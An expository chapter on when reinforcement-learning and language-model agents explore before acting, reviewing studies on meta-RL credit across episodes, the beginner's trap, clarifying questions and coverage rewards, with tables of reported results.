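Hubinger and the defenders of reward maximisation agree that an agent will look first when the benefit counts towards its return, but they disagree about how often it does. The delivery robot that opened an unused door got no credit for finding the shortcut behind it, because the shortcut helped only with later deliveries. A designer can give the robot that credit without an exploration bonus by adding up its return over several deliveries.

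Meta-reinforcement learning does this when it lets the agent keep its memory across a series of deliveries in each building and adds up the reward from the whole series, called a *trial*. Opening the door on the first delivery then raises the total that training maximises, just as listening does in the Tiger problem.

The size of the gain depends on how much later episodes count. In the two-button problem without the danger, trying the unknown button loses an average of 0.4 points in the first episode and gains 0.4 in each later one. Suppose a trial has three episodes, and each counts for a fraction g of the one before. The gain from trying is

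−0.4 + 0.4g + 0.4g²

With g = 0.9, the gain is 0.284, so the agent tries the button. With g = 0.6, the gain is −0.016, so the agent stays with the button it knows. With g = 0, the agent again maximises one episode at a time.

### When a greedy agent explores

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent would explore if its training rewarded nothing but success at the task. They proposed three conditions:

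- The environment recurs, so that what the agent learns early stays useful.
- The agent remembers earlier episodes.
- Training gives early actions credit for rewards that arrive in later episodes.

Their agents faced the same environment for a block of episodes. After each episode, the block had a 1/n chance of ending and a new environment replacing the old one, so a block lasted n episodes on average. In one task, the agent chose among three slot machines, each with its own fixed chance of paying out, and an episode was in effect a single pull. The other task was *Frozen Lake*, a small grid with holes. An agent earned 1/t points if it reached the goal in t steps, and nothing if it didn't reach the goal.

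The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model adapted to read a sequence of past actions, observations and rewards and estimate the value of each possible next action. Its memory was the number of recent *tokens*, or units of text, that it could read. Rewards in the next episode counted 0.9 times as much as rewards in the current one. The table gives scores on a scale where 0 is the average for random actions and 1 is the score of an agent with knowledge of the environment. Thompson sampling is another name for posterior sampling, in which an agent acts on a random draw from its beliefs.

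| Average episodes per block | Slot machines, trained agent | Slot machines, Thompson sampling | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Memory mattered as much as recurrence. With blocks of 30 episodes, the slot-machine agent scored 0.792 with a memory of 256 tokens, 0.547 with 64 and −0.052 with 32. Frozen Lake episodes take up more tokens, and the score there had already fallen to 0.120 with a memory of 256 tokens.

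These scores measure exploration only indirectly. An agent that gathers information but forgets it, or moves to a new environment before it can use it, scores no better than one that never gathered any. The low scores show that exploration brought no benefit under those conditions, but they don't necessarily show that the agent stopped exploring.

The agent's movements on one Frozen Lake map give more direct evidence. Over ten trials, the agent spent 9.1% of its time steps in holes during the first three episodes and almost none at the goal. From the eighth episode onwards, it spent 0.2% in holes and 2.1% at the goal. The agent searched outwards from the start and became good at avoiding holes after falling into quite a few. It put gathering information ahead of avoiding hazards, which was reasonable because a fall lost it only that episode's reward. Some trials went less well because the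 agent kept walking into walls, or because it found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

The paper's main experiment fits Hubinger's argument, although its title suggests that he was wrong. The objective was greedy in that it had no bonus for exploring. But it still counted rewards from later episodes, so the benefit of exploring fell within what training rewarded.

### Exploration without credit for later episodes

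Rentschler and Roberts posed a harder test for Hubinger's argument when they set the discount between episodes to zero, so that training credited an action only with rewards from the same episode. The score in Frozen Lake fell sharply, from 0.670 to 0.408, but stayed far above random. Performance on the slot machines hardly changed.

They explain this with what they call *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. With no credit for later episodes, the network's estimate for a slot machine should be its average payout on the next pull, and an agent that always chose the highest average might never try the others. They suggest that when a language model is given a long, messy history, its estimate is closer to a random draw from the plausible payouts. Choosing the highest draw is roughly Thompson sampling, which often tries uncertain machines at first and chooses more consistently as evidence accumulates.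 In support, they found that the agent's choices varied a lot between trials at the start and became more consistent later.

The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the mechanism. The variation could have a simpler cause. Before each test, they filled the agent's memory with the results of random actions, so each trial began with a different history. An agent that merely picked the machine with the best average so far would also have chosen differently from trial to trial.

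An agent that gives no weight to future rewards will still explore when trying something new is the best immediate bet. Suppose each machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untried machine then has an estimated chance of one half, and one that failed on its only pull has an estimated chance of one third. An agent that cares only about the next pull will therefore switch to the untried machine, much as the short-sighted agent in the Tiger problem listened because opening a door looked worse. But it stops exploring too early. If the first machine pays out on its first pull, its estimate rises to two thirds, and the agent will stay with it as long as the estimate remains above one half, even if the untried machine next to it pays nine times in ten.

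So exploration can persist as a side effect when training does not reward it. Hubinger's claim was about incentives, and the drop in Frozen Lake suggests that this side effect is a poor replacement for an incentive to explore when a discovery takes several steps.

### The exploration that the researchers supplied

In these experiments, Rentschler and Roberts generated the agents' training data beforehand by choosing actions uniformly at random, and the network learned to estimate values from those records. The random player had tried every machine, fallen into holes and sometimes reached the goal. The network could therefore learn from these examples that exploring was worthwhile, without having to discover it through its own actions.

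In Shah's terms, the policy's exploration emerged from reward, while the learning algorithm's exploration was random by design. Random exploration works on a small grid, where random steps reach the goal reasonably often. On the 20-step chain, where a random player succeeds about once in a million episodes, the records would contain almost nothing to learn from. The experiment shows what a trained agent does in a new environment, but not how an agent could learn to explore without data from random exploration, or how much harm it would do while learning.

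### Spending the first attempt

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had the agent generate its own data. Their method, LaMer, trains a language model on trials that allow up to three attempts at the same task and end at the first success. If an attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, then starts again from the same position with the reflection and a record of the failed attempt in its memory.

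Training credits an action at step t of attempt n with

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ′g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ′²g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the current attempt, g₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the return of the whole next attempt, and γ′ is the discount between attempts, normally 0.6. A success earns 10 points and a failure earns none. Ignoring discounting within an attempt, an opening move gets 10 points of credit if the agent succeeds on the first attempt, 6 if it succeeds on the second and 3.6 if it succeeds on the third. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the move would get no credit for success on a later attempt.

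The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared LaMer with several ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. The best of these, GiGPO, used the same number of attempts per training update as LaMer. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
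| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper, a 6 × 6 board hides three mines. Each safe square the agent opens shows how many of its neighbours contain mines, and opening a mine ends the attempt. The next attempt starts from the same position, so hitting a mine also reveals a square to avoid. The agent with ordinary training does better than the LaMer agent on the first attempt but hardly improves afterwards, and the LaMer agent is 19 points ahead within three attempts.

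Each agent does better on what its training rewarded. After two attempts, the success rates were 54.9% for GiGPO and 66.4% for LaMer. If a success is worth 10 points on the first attempt, 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third, the GiGPO agent averages 5.20 points on the first attempt and 5.38 over the trial, while the LaMer agent averages 4.41 and 6.04. The discount between attempts shifts the balance between first-attempt and whole-trial performance. Jiang and colleagues found that a discount of about 0.9 helped on MineSweeper, while 0.6 worked best on the other two tasks.

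Exploration probably doesn't account for the whole difference. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent can see the entire board, so it has nothing to look for. LaMer still gained 12 points there within three attempts, presumably because the agent learned to correct its mistakes. The GiGPO agent also had no record of its earlier attempts in the main comparison. When the researchers gave it one, it solved 60.4% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, which leaves 14 points for the difference in training. LaMer also doesn't always do worse on the first attempt. With a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 47.7% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 39.1% for GiGPO.

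But with Qwen3-4B, rewarding the whole trial taught the agent to sacrifice early attempts. This is prudent in a game where a failed attempt has no penalty and another always follows. Someone clearing real mines gets only one attempt. On the first attempt at the game, the LaMer agent fails 56% of the time and the GiGPO agent 48%.

Between these extremes, each failure might have some chance of ending the trial permanently. If both agents behave as they did in the experiment, the reported success rates imply that the LaMer agent still solves more boards overall until that chance passes about 64%. But this calculation counts only unsolved boards. If each mine also injures somebody, the LaMer agent's early failures do more harm than the calculation suggests, and its training reward left out that harm too. Rewarding an agent over a longer period makes it more willing to explore, but makes it safer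 only if the reward also counts the harm it does while exploring.

### Asking before answering

An AI assistant faces a similar choice between guessing and asking when a user's request is ambiguous. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that common training methods discourage asking because they reward each reply separately. A clarifying question doesn't contain the answer, so a plausible guess can earn a higher reward even when the question would have led to a better result two turns later.

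In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code based on wrong assumptions, such as that common words should be removed. The other first asks about the user's preferences. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second had no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the score included the following turns.

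Wu and colleagues therefore reward each reply based on how the conversation continues. Another language model simulates the user for up to two more turns, and the reward is the average score of these simulated conversations. The score combines task success with a rating for interactivity, minus a penalty for length.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way on programming tasks, then tested it on questions about written passages, some of them ambiguous. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification.

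| Model | Question ambiguous | Question clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before this training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after this training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

The trained model asked about 37 percentage points more often when it needed to, but also 18 points more often when it didn't need to, so part of the change was a general increase in asking.

The longer horizon may not be the only cause. The judge that rated interactivity had instructions to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the reward included something close to an exploration bonus. A separate test on document editing suggests that the horizon also contributed. When the researchers applied the same combination of scores to the immediate reply alone, the model produced worse documents and was less interactive than when they also counted later turns. But that test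 did not measure how often the model asked for clarification, so we can't tell how much of the rise to 52.8% came from the horizon.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the two causes more clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables, and let it ask a simulated user up to three questions before answering. They rewarded one version only for the quality of its final answer, but credited that reward to the whole conversation, so the return included the benefit of asking. This model asked questions on only 8.7% of ambiguous queries.

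Another version also earned 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query, and lost 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. It earned more when the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. This version asked about 87.3% of ambiguous queries and gave better answers, scoring 0.795 compared with 0.683. It also asked about 26.0% of clear queries, up from 3.5%. Li and colleagues ran each version only once. The model they started from never asked anything in their tests, so training on answers alone may have had few useful questions to reinforce.

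Other designers reward the questions directly. For software-engineering tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses a larger language model to score the clarifying questions that a smaller one writes. One of its checks is whether the information already given answers the question.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses what amounts to a conversational version of the Tiger problem. A shopper mentions an item that could be any of several on a list, and the assistant must work out which one. A correct answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1, with a limit of three questions. If two items remain, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly scores 0.9. Even if the assistant needs all three questions, it can still score 0.7. The reward therefore includes the benefit of looking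 first, which is plainly the best policy here.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate an ideal questioner that knew which item the shopper meant. The model learned to ask about every ambiguous item and no clear one, and averaged 0.938 points. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the points as the only reward. Two established methods, GRPO and ArCHer, made the model slightly worse. With GRPO, one of five runs stopped asking second questions and ended at 0.881. With ArCHer, the average fell to 0.918. When two questions were needed, the ArCHer model asked the right number 65% of the time, compared with 89% for the model trained only by imitation, and most of its mistakes came from answering too early.

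A third method trained only the choice between asking and answering, and left the wording of questions and answers fixed. It averaged 0.940, so rewarding the outcome can maintain careful questioning. Results from the other two methods show that training may move a model away from the careful policy even when the model starts close to it and the reward favours it.

The table sets out when looking first should emerge from the task's reward, given when the benefit arrives and what training counts.

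| Where the benefit lands | What training counts | Should looking first emerge? |
|---|---|---|
| In the next reward | The next reward | Yes, but only while looking is the best immediate bet |
| Later in the same episode | The whole episode | Yes, provided that training finds the policy |
| Later in the same conversation | The next reply alone | No; a plausible guess scores better |
| In a later episode that the agent can connect to this one through memory | The whole trial | Yes, including through failed attempts if these are free |
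| In a later episode that the agent can connect to this one through memory | The current episode | Only as a side effect |
| In a later episode, after the agent has forgotten or the environment has changed | Either | No; the information is of no use by then |
| In later training, through changes to the policy | The episode or the trial | No; designers have to add a bonus, random actions or ready-made data |

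## Does training find the careful policy when it is the best one?

Even when the reward includes the benefit of looking first, training may not find the policy that looks. Most training algorithms change a policy a little at a time, based on how well it does now. They can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a policy that any small change makes worse, although a very different policy would earn much more reward. Exploration is prone to this problem because gathering information doesn't help an agent that can't use it, and an agent can't learn to use information it never gathers.

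### How a beginner learns not to look

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) studied this trap in a game called Dark Treasure Rooms. An agent moves around a grid and sees only its own coordinates. Some squares hold a reward, which is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 2 points, and the agent collects it by stepping on the square. It plays ten episodes on the same grid and remembers the earlier ones. The agent is trained on the total reward from all ten.

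One reward square in three is good, and a good one is worth 1 point on average. A bad one averages −2, so stepping on an unknown reward square loses 1 point on average. Suppose the agent does this once, in the first episode. In each of the nine later episodes, it returns with probability g if the square was good and with probability b if it was bad. Trying the square is then worth

−1 + 9 × (g × 1/3 × 1 − b × 2/3 × 2) = −1 + 3g − 12b

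| Chance of returning to a good square | Chance of returning to a bad square | Value of trying the square |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | −2.8 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

An agent that never moves scores zero. Trying the square is therefore a good idea for an agent that can use what it learns and a bad one for a beginner. Norman and Clune describe how this traps the beginner in four steps:

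1. At the start of training, the agent acts more or less at random and can't reliably use what it finds.
2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward.
3. Training responds by making exploration rarer.
4. Without exploration, the agent has nothing from which to learn to use information, so it stays where it is.

They report that longer training doesn't help. Hubinger attributed the lack of exploration to a return that leaves out later episodes, but here the return included them in full.

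Their simplest test was a set of slot machines that the agent could play 100 times. The first machine always gave 0.5 points. The others averaged zero as a group, but the best of them gave more than 0.5, so the best policy was to find that machine and keep playing it. The researchers trained agents with RL², a standard method in which a single network with memory learns to maximise its total reward. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to play only the first machine and scored exactly 50. The average over all five was 56.1, so the remaining run must have scored about 80. First-Explore, the researchers' own method, averaged 127.7.

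Exploring was feasible, since Thompson sampling scored 123.3 without any training. When the first machine was changed to pay nothing, the RL² agent also explored and did well, so the guaranteed half-point had been stopping it from exploring.

The table gives total rewards in all three of Norman and Clune's environments. VariBAD trains a network to infer which environment it is in, and HyperX adds a bonus for novelty that fades during training. Norman and Clune left these two out of the slot-machine test because both methods did badly even when the first machine paid nothing.

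| Environment | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In Ray Maze, the agent can see three reward locations but can't tell whether they are treasures or traps. Each has a 30% chance of giving +1 and otherwise gives −1, and only the first one the agent reaches in an episode counts. The agents trained with RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and never reached a reward location. No policy can average more than 0.64.

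The spinning agents avoid every hazard, so in one sense they are careful. But they have stopped learning, like the cautious controller that turned itself off, though here a short horizon isn't the cause.

An exploration bonus may not solve the problem either. In the treasure rooms, the HyperX agent, which was trained with one, moved more than the others, but mostly over squares it had already visited, and it failed to use what it found.

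### Training one policy to explore and another to exploit

First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. The exploit policy uses the record of the exploration so far to score as many points as it can in one episode. The explore policy gets credit when its episode helps the exploit policy beat its previous best in that environment. Points that the explore policy loses don't count against it, so training no longer favors standing still over exploring while the exploit policy is still learning.

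After training, the researchers test how many episodes the agent should explore before it switches to exploiting, and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. In the treasure rooms, the best split was two episodes of exploring and eight of exploiting. The agent then scored 2.0, more than the 1.78 that a perfect agent would earn if it explored in only one episode.

First-Explore gathers information better because it ignores losses during exploration, but this also removes the agent's incentive to avoid hazards while it explores. In the physical world, those losses may be injuries. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe in somebody's home and endangers people or damages the kitchen, even though it receives negative rewards for doing so. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training, but did not test one.

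Training on whole trials doesn't always lead into the trap. Agents in Frozen Lake and agents trained with LaMer learned to explore, but a failed attempt earned them no less than doing nothing. They also had help at the start, from random training data in Frozen Lake and from a capable language model in LaMer.

Hubinger's claim that exploration within a run comes naturally therefore needs a qualification. When exploring means giving up a sure reward and the agent can't yet use what it learns, designers may have to reward exploration separately, even if its benefit already counts towards the return.

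### When exploring is free

The trap can also arise when exploring loses no reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that get one episode purely for exploration, followed by episodes in which reward counts. It illustrates a "chicken-and-egg problem" with a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients helps the robot only if it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. If it searches well and then burns the meal, it gets a low reward and learns to search differently.

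Their remedy, DREAM, uses a label that identifies each training kitchen. Training has two parts:

- The exploitation policy receives the label, so it can learn to cook without having to search. It might learn, for instance, that the flour is on the top shelf in kitchen 12. A penalty on the amount of information taken from the label encourages it to keep only what it needs for cooking and discard details such as the colour of the walls.
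- The exploration policy doesn't receive the label. It earns reward when its search reveals the same information that the exploitation policy kept.

A new kitchen has no label, so the exploitation policy uses the record of the search instead. Liu and colleagues prove that the best solution to the two separate objectives is also the best way to explore and exploit overall, if the policies are flexible enough and there are enough training problems. They also prove, in a simple example, that DREAM reduces the experience needed by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length. In their experiments, which included navigating a 3D environment with rare rewards, DREAM got 90% more reward than earlier methods.

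DREAM does not reward novelty for its own sake, because its exploration policy's target comes from the task. But someone has to supply the labels and a set of training kitchens where a robot can safely learn to cook.

### A lock with no clues

First-Explore and DREAM both rely on the agent learning something by exploring. In some partially observable environments, the agent can learn almost nothing until it has succeeded, so no training method can find the best policy quickly.

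Suppose the delivery robot has to open a door by entering the correct sequence of 20 left or right button presses. A wrong press jams the lock for the rest of the episode, but the keypad looks and sounds the same whether or not the lock has jammed.

There are 2²⁰ possible codes, or 1,048,576. A failed episode rules out only the code the robot tried, so even the best possible learner needs about 524,000 episodes on average. Adding one press to the code doubles that number. The best policy is simple and earns the full reward every time, but the robot can't see how far it has got, unlike an agent on the 20-step chain.

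Now add a light that comes on as soon as the lock jams. Each failed episode reveals the correct button for one more step, so the robot will fail at most 20 times. A less helpful light would also make the problem manageable:

- **The light is unreliable.** Suppose it shows the lock's true condition only 60% of the time after each press. The robot can test a button about 260 times at each step and go with the majority. After about 5,200 episodes, it will have the right code with roughly 99% probability.
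- **The light is delayed.** Suppose it works only after every fifth press. Each group of five presses has 32 possible orders, so the robot fails at most 31 times per group, or 124 times in total.

The problem becomes learnable when observations depend at least weakly on the hidden state and that dependence shows up within a few steps. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the longest stretch of steps that reveals nothing. Prior knowledge also helps. A robot that knew the code was one of 50 would fail at most 49 times.

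### Do language models look first?

Large language models bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new environment. A model that already knows what drawers and manuals are for can use information from the start, so it might avoid the beginner's trap. In studies from 2026, the results differ greatly between models.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from task success. They used three text-based environments: ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where agents do simple experiments; and TextCraft, where agents gather materials and work out recipes. For each environment, the researchers took a list of checkpoints, such as rooms to enter, objects to find and drawers to open, from the program's internal records. *Coverage* is the share of these checkpoints that an agent reaches, so reaching 12 of 40 gives a coverage of 30%.

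The agents had up to 100 steps to learn as much as possible, with no other task. Each agent then summarised what it had found, and a separate copy of Qwen3-4B used the summary to attempt tasks. The table gives coverage in per cent, with the average number of steps in brackets. The last column gives the percentage-point change in Qwen3-4B's success rate compared with having no summary.

| Explorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage | Change in task success |
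|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 (36.8) | 32.1 (63.4) | 15.2 (50.8) | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on task reward | 11.2 (11.8) | 15.4 (7.4) | 11.3 (8.7) | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 (19.2) | 29.3 (87.8) | 20.6 (21.9) | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task reward | 32.8 (35.5) | 12.9 (43.4) | 10.8 (14.5) | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 (22.5) | 33.7 (97.5) | 22.1 (65.9) | 30.9 | −1.7 |
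| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 (24.8) | 38.7 (50.8) | 57.6 (31.4) | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 (61.9) | 89.3 (97.8) | 82.5 (97.3) | 89.5 | +8.6 |

The small open models, released in 2024 and 2025, often stopped early or went in circles, and their summaries did slightly more harm than good. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, explored almost everything, and its summaries helped.

Training on task reward alone reduced the small models' coverage by about 10 points. In one example, a task-trained model looked round a bedroom once and reported that it was done. But low coverage in this test doesn't prove that the model had become careless, because an agent without a task has no later decision for the information to improve. Behaviour during tasks is better evidence. In failed attempts, the task-trained agent had a repeated-action rate of 63.4%, an information-seeking rate of 1.0% and an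 error-recovery rate of zero.

The test doesn't show why Claude explored so well, because the researchers did not control its training. Its developer may have rewarded exploration directly, or rewarded success on such a wide range of tasks that exploring usually helped.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) also found that newer models look first, in a game where looking uses energy. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only a small, unreliable window of the grid. It can use energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden squares. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their looking in the first few steps, then mostly moved.

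Looking first did not guarantee success. These four models completed between 34% and 50% of games on the smallest grid and between 26% and 38% on the largest. Qwen3-235B completed 2% on the smallest and none on the others. Agents also needed to stay careful after the opening, because hazards spread and movement could become less reliable every 25 steps. Those that rarely looked again may have missed such changes.

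The four models that scanned first were all released in 2025, as was Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between them and the smaller open models is so wide that results for Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 are a poor guide to newer systems.

An agent can also complete a task without having found out much about its surroundings. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents play text adventures and then quizzed them about what was there, a method they call Task2Quiz. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of its tasks but answered only 50.2% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks (34.4%) but answered 58.6% of the questions correctly.

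GPT-5.1 got 62.5% of questions about the location of objects right, which an agent can often answer from a single observation. It got only 35.9% right on properties such as whether a box was locked, which an agent has to test. GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap. The researchers attribute the gap to too little exploration, because training usually favours finishing a task in as few steps as possible. But the quiz marked a question as unanswerable if the agent had never had the chance to learn the answer, so some of the errors may come from agents that claimed to know things they hadn't checked.

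### Do they use what they find?

Looking helps only if the agent acts on the result. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents were likely to see them. In Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday tasks such as managing emails), it was an extra command with a description of what it did. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, all models from 2025.

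| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

An agent might have good reasons to leave such a file alone, such as suspecting a trap or regarding its use as cheating. The researchers therefore had GLM-4.7 classify what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in their reasoning after seeing a solution they did not use. It classified no cases as suspicion and at most 4.9% as a stated preference for working independently. Usually the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and carried on.

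Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, but prompts also changed the result. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, just as it found the solution, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, it used the solution in 53% of Terminal-Bench runs instead of 37%. When they told it to find the file and run it, it did so in 95%. The model could use the information, but often did not do so unprompted. It also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, and did so in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting.

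In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap inside the network. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (both 2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025). In one environment, an agent had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. It could see only the four neighbouring squares, but it kept a record of the squares it had seen. Qwen2.5-7B got stuck going back and forth in 81% of its runs.

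The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the network's internal activity, to predict which move was best given the map so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move and the agent chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the agent chose the best move and the probe missed it. The results in a simulated online shop were similar but less one-sided. The researchers then shifted the internal activity in a direction associated with better moves. Success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B.

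A successful probe shows that the network contains enough information to identify the best move, but the network may not have computed which move that is. The experiment also provides little evidence about when to look. It defined the best move as the one on the shortest route to the goal, treating unseen squares as free, so a move earned no credit for revealing what was in them. These agents failed to act on what they had already observed.

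### Rewarding exploration as well as success

An agent that ignores much of what it finds gains less from looking, so training on task success does less to encourage looking. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b acted on only 46% of the solutions it saw. Pretrained models may therefore face a milder version of the beginner's trap, in which they know how to use information but often don't.

Engländer and colleagues tried to correct this with three kinds of fine-tuning on examples, and none increased the use of planted solutions. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on its first attempt than a model fine-tuned on a broader range of command-line tasks (44.2% against 34.5%). But it used the planted solution less often, and it solved fewer tasks when both models had ten attempts.

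Ye and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. They alternated between task attempts, which they rewarded for success, and free exploration, which they rewarded for coverage, with five task attempts for every exploration run. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved in the three environments, both when the agent went straight to the task and when it could explore first.

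| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Task only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Coverage only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Task and coverage | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

The agents trained only on tasks gained nothing from a chance to explore first. Those trained with both rewards gained about 2 points from it, and did better than the task-only agents even without it. In one task, which was to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine, the agent that had learned to explore finished in seven steps. The task-only agent spent most of its 100 steps searching cupboards and ended by repeating the cooling command far from the fridge.

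Most of the improvement still came from the task reward, which raised success by 43 to 51 points on its own. Adding a coverage reward brought another 3 points, or about 6 if the agent could explore first. The ratio of task attempts to exploration runs also mattered. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B solved 90.5% of tasks when trained with five task attempts per exploration run, but only 60.9% with ten exploration runs per task attempt. It solved 84.6% with no coverage reward.

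The coverage reward relied on a list of everything worth finding, which the researchers could extract from the program behind each environment. The designer of a delivery robot has no such list for a building the robot has never entered. The reward also treated every checkpoint as safe to reach. This does no harm in a simulated kitchen, but in a real building the robot would get the same reward for opening a dangerous door as for opening a harmless one.

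## Does learned care extend to unfamiliar dangers and to a mistaken goal?

A policy that was careful throughout training can still be careless in the first new building it enters. It may never have encountered that building's dangers in training. Training may also have discouraged it from looking around, if it learned its training buildings so well that looking only wasted time. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this second problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters to feed them.

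The robot can find the otters by reading a hand-drawn map of the zoo or by peeking through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With practice, it learns to read the map of every training zoo perfectly, so it earns more there by reading the map and learns not to peek. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better in a new zoo, but the robot has already learned to avoid it.

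### Uncertainty in a fully visible world

The map shows where the otters are, so formally the robot sees its whole situation, but it hasn't experienced enough maps. Researchers call the resulting uncertainty *epistemic* because it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than chance. Ghosh and colleagues show that this uncertainty turns a fully observable task into a partially observable one, which they call an *epistemic POMDP*.

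After training, many different environments are still consistent with everything the agent has experienced. For the zookeeper, each corresponds to a different way of reading maps that fits all the training zoos. In the epistemic POMDP, every episode begins with a random draw of one of these environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The agent then acts in it until the episode ends, without knowing which one it is in. If D is the training experience and J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M, the policy's score is

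J(π) = E_M [ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this score equals the policy's expected return after training if the agent's prior was right. The best policy for new situations is therefore the best policy for a POMDP, and it may have to gather information before acting, remember it and hedge. Ordinary training optimizes the policy for the training environments, as if the agent had no uncertainty left.

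### Guessing until the answer is right

Ghosh and colleagues used pictures of clothes to demonstrate the problem. An agent sees a picture and chooses one of ten labels. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point and guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends when it guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

Researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The agent learned to give each picture the same label every time, which is the best policy when it knows the correct label. When it mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended. More exploration during training would not have helped, because the researchers had already given the algorithm the result of every possible guess for every training picture.

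Suppose the agent should give a new picture a 70% chance of being a shirt, 20% of being a coat and 10% of being a dress. The table compares four ways of guessing.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 6.0 |
| After one mistake, guess at random among all ten labels | 2.6 |
| Always guess at random, with probabilities based on square roots | 1.6 |
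| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.4 |

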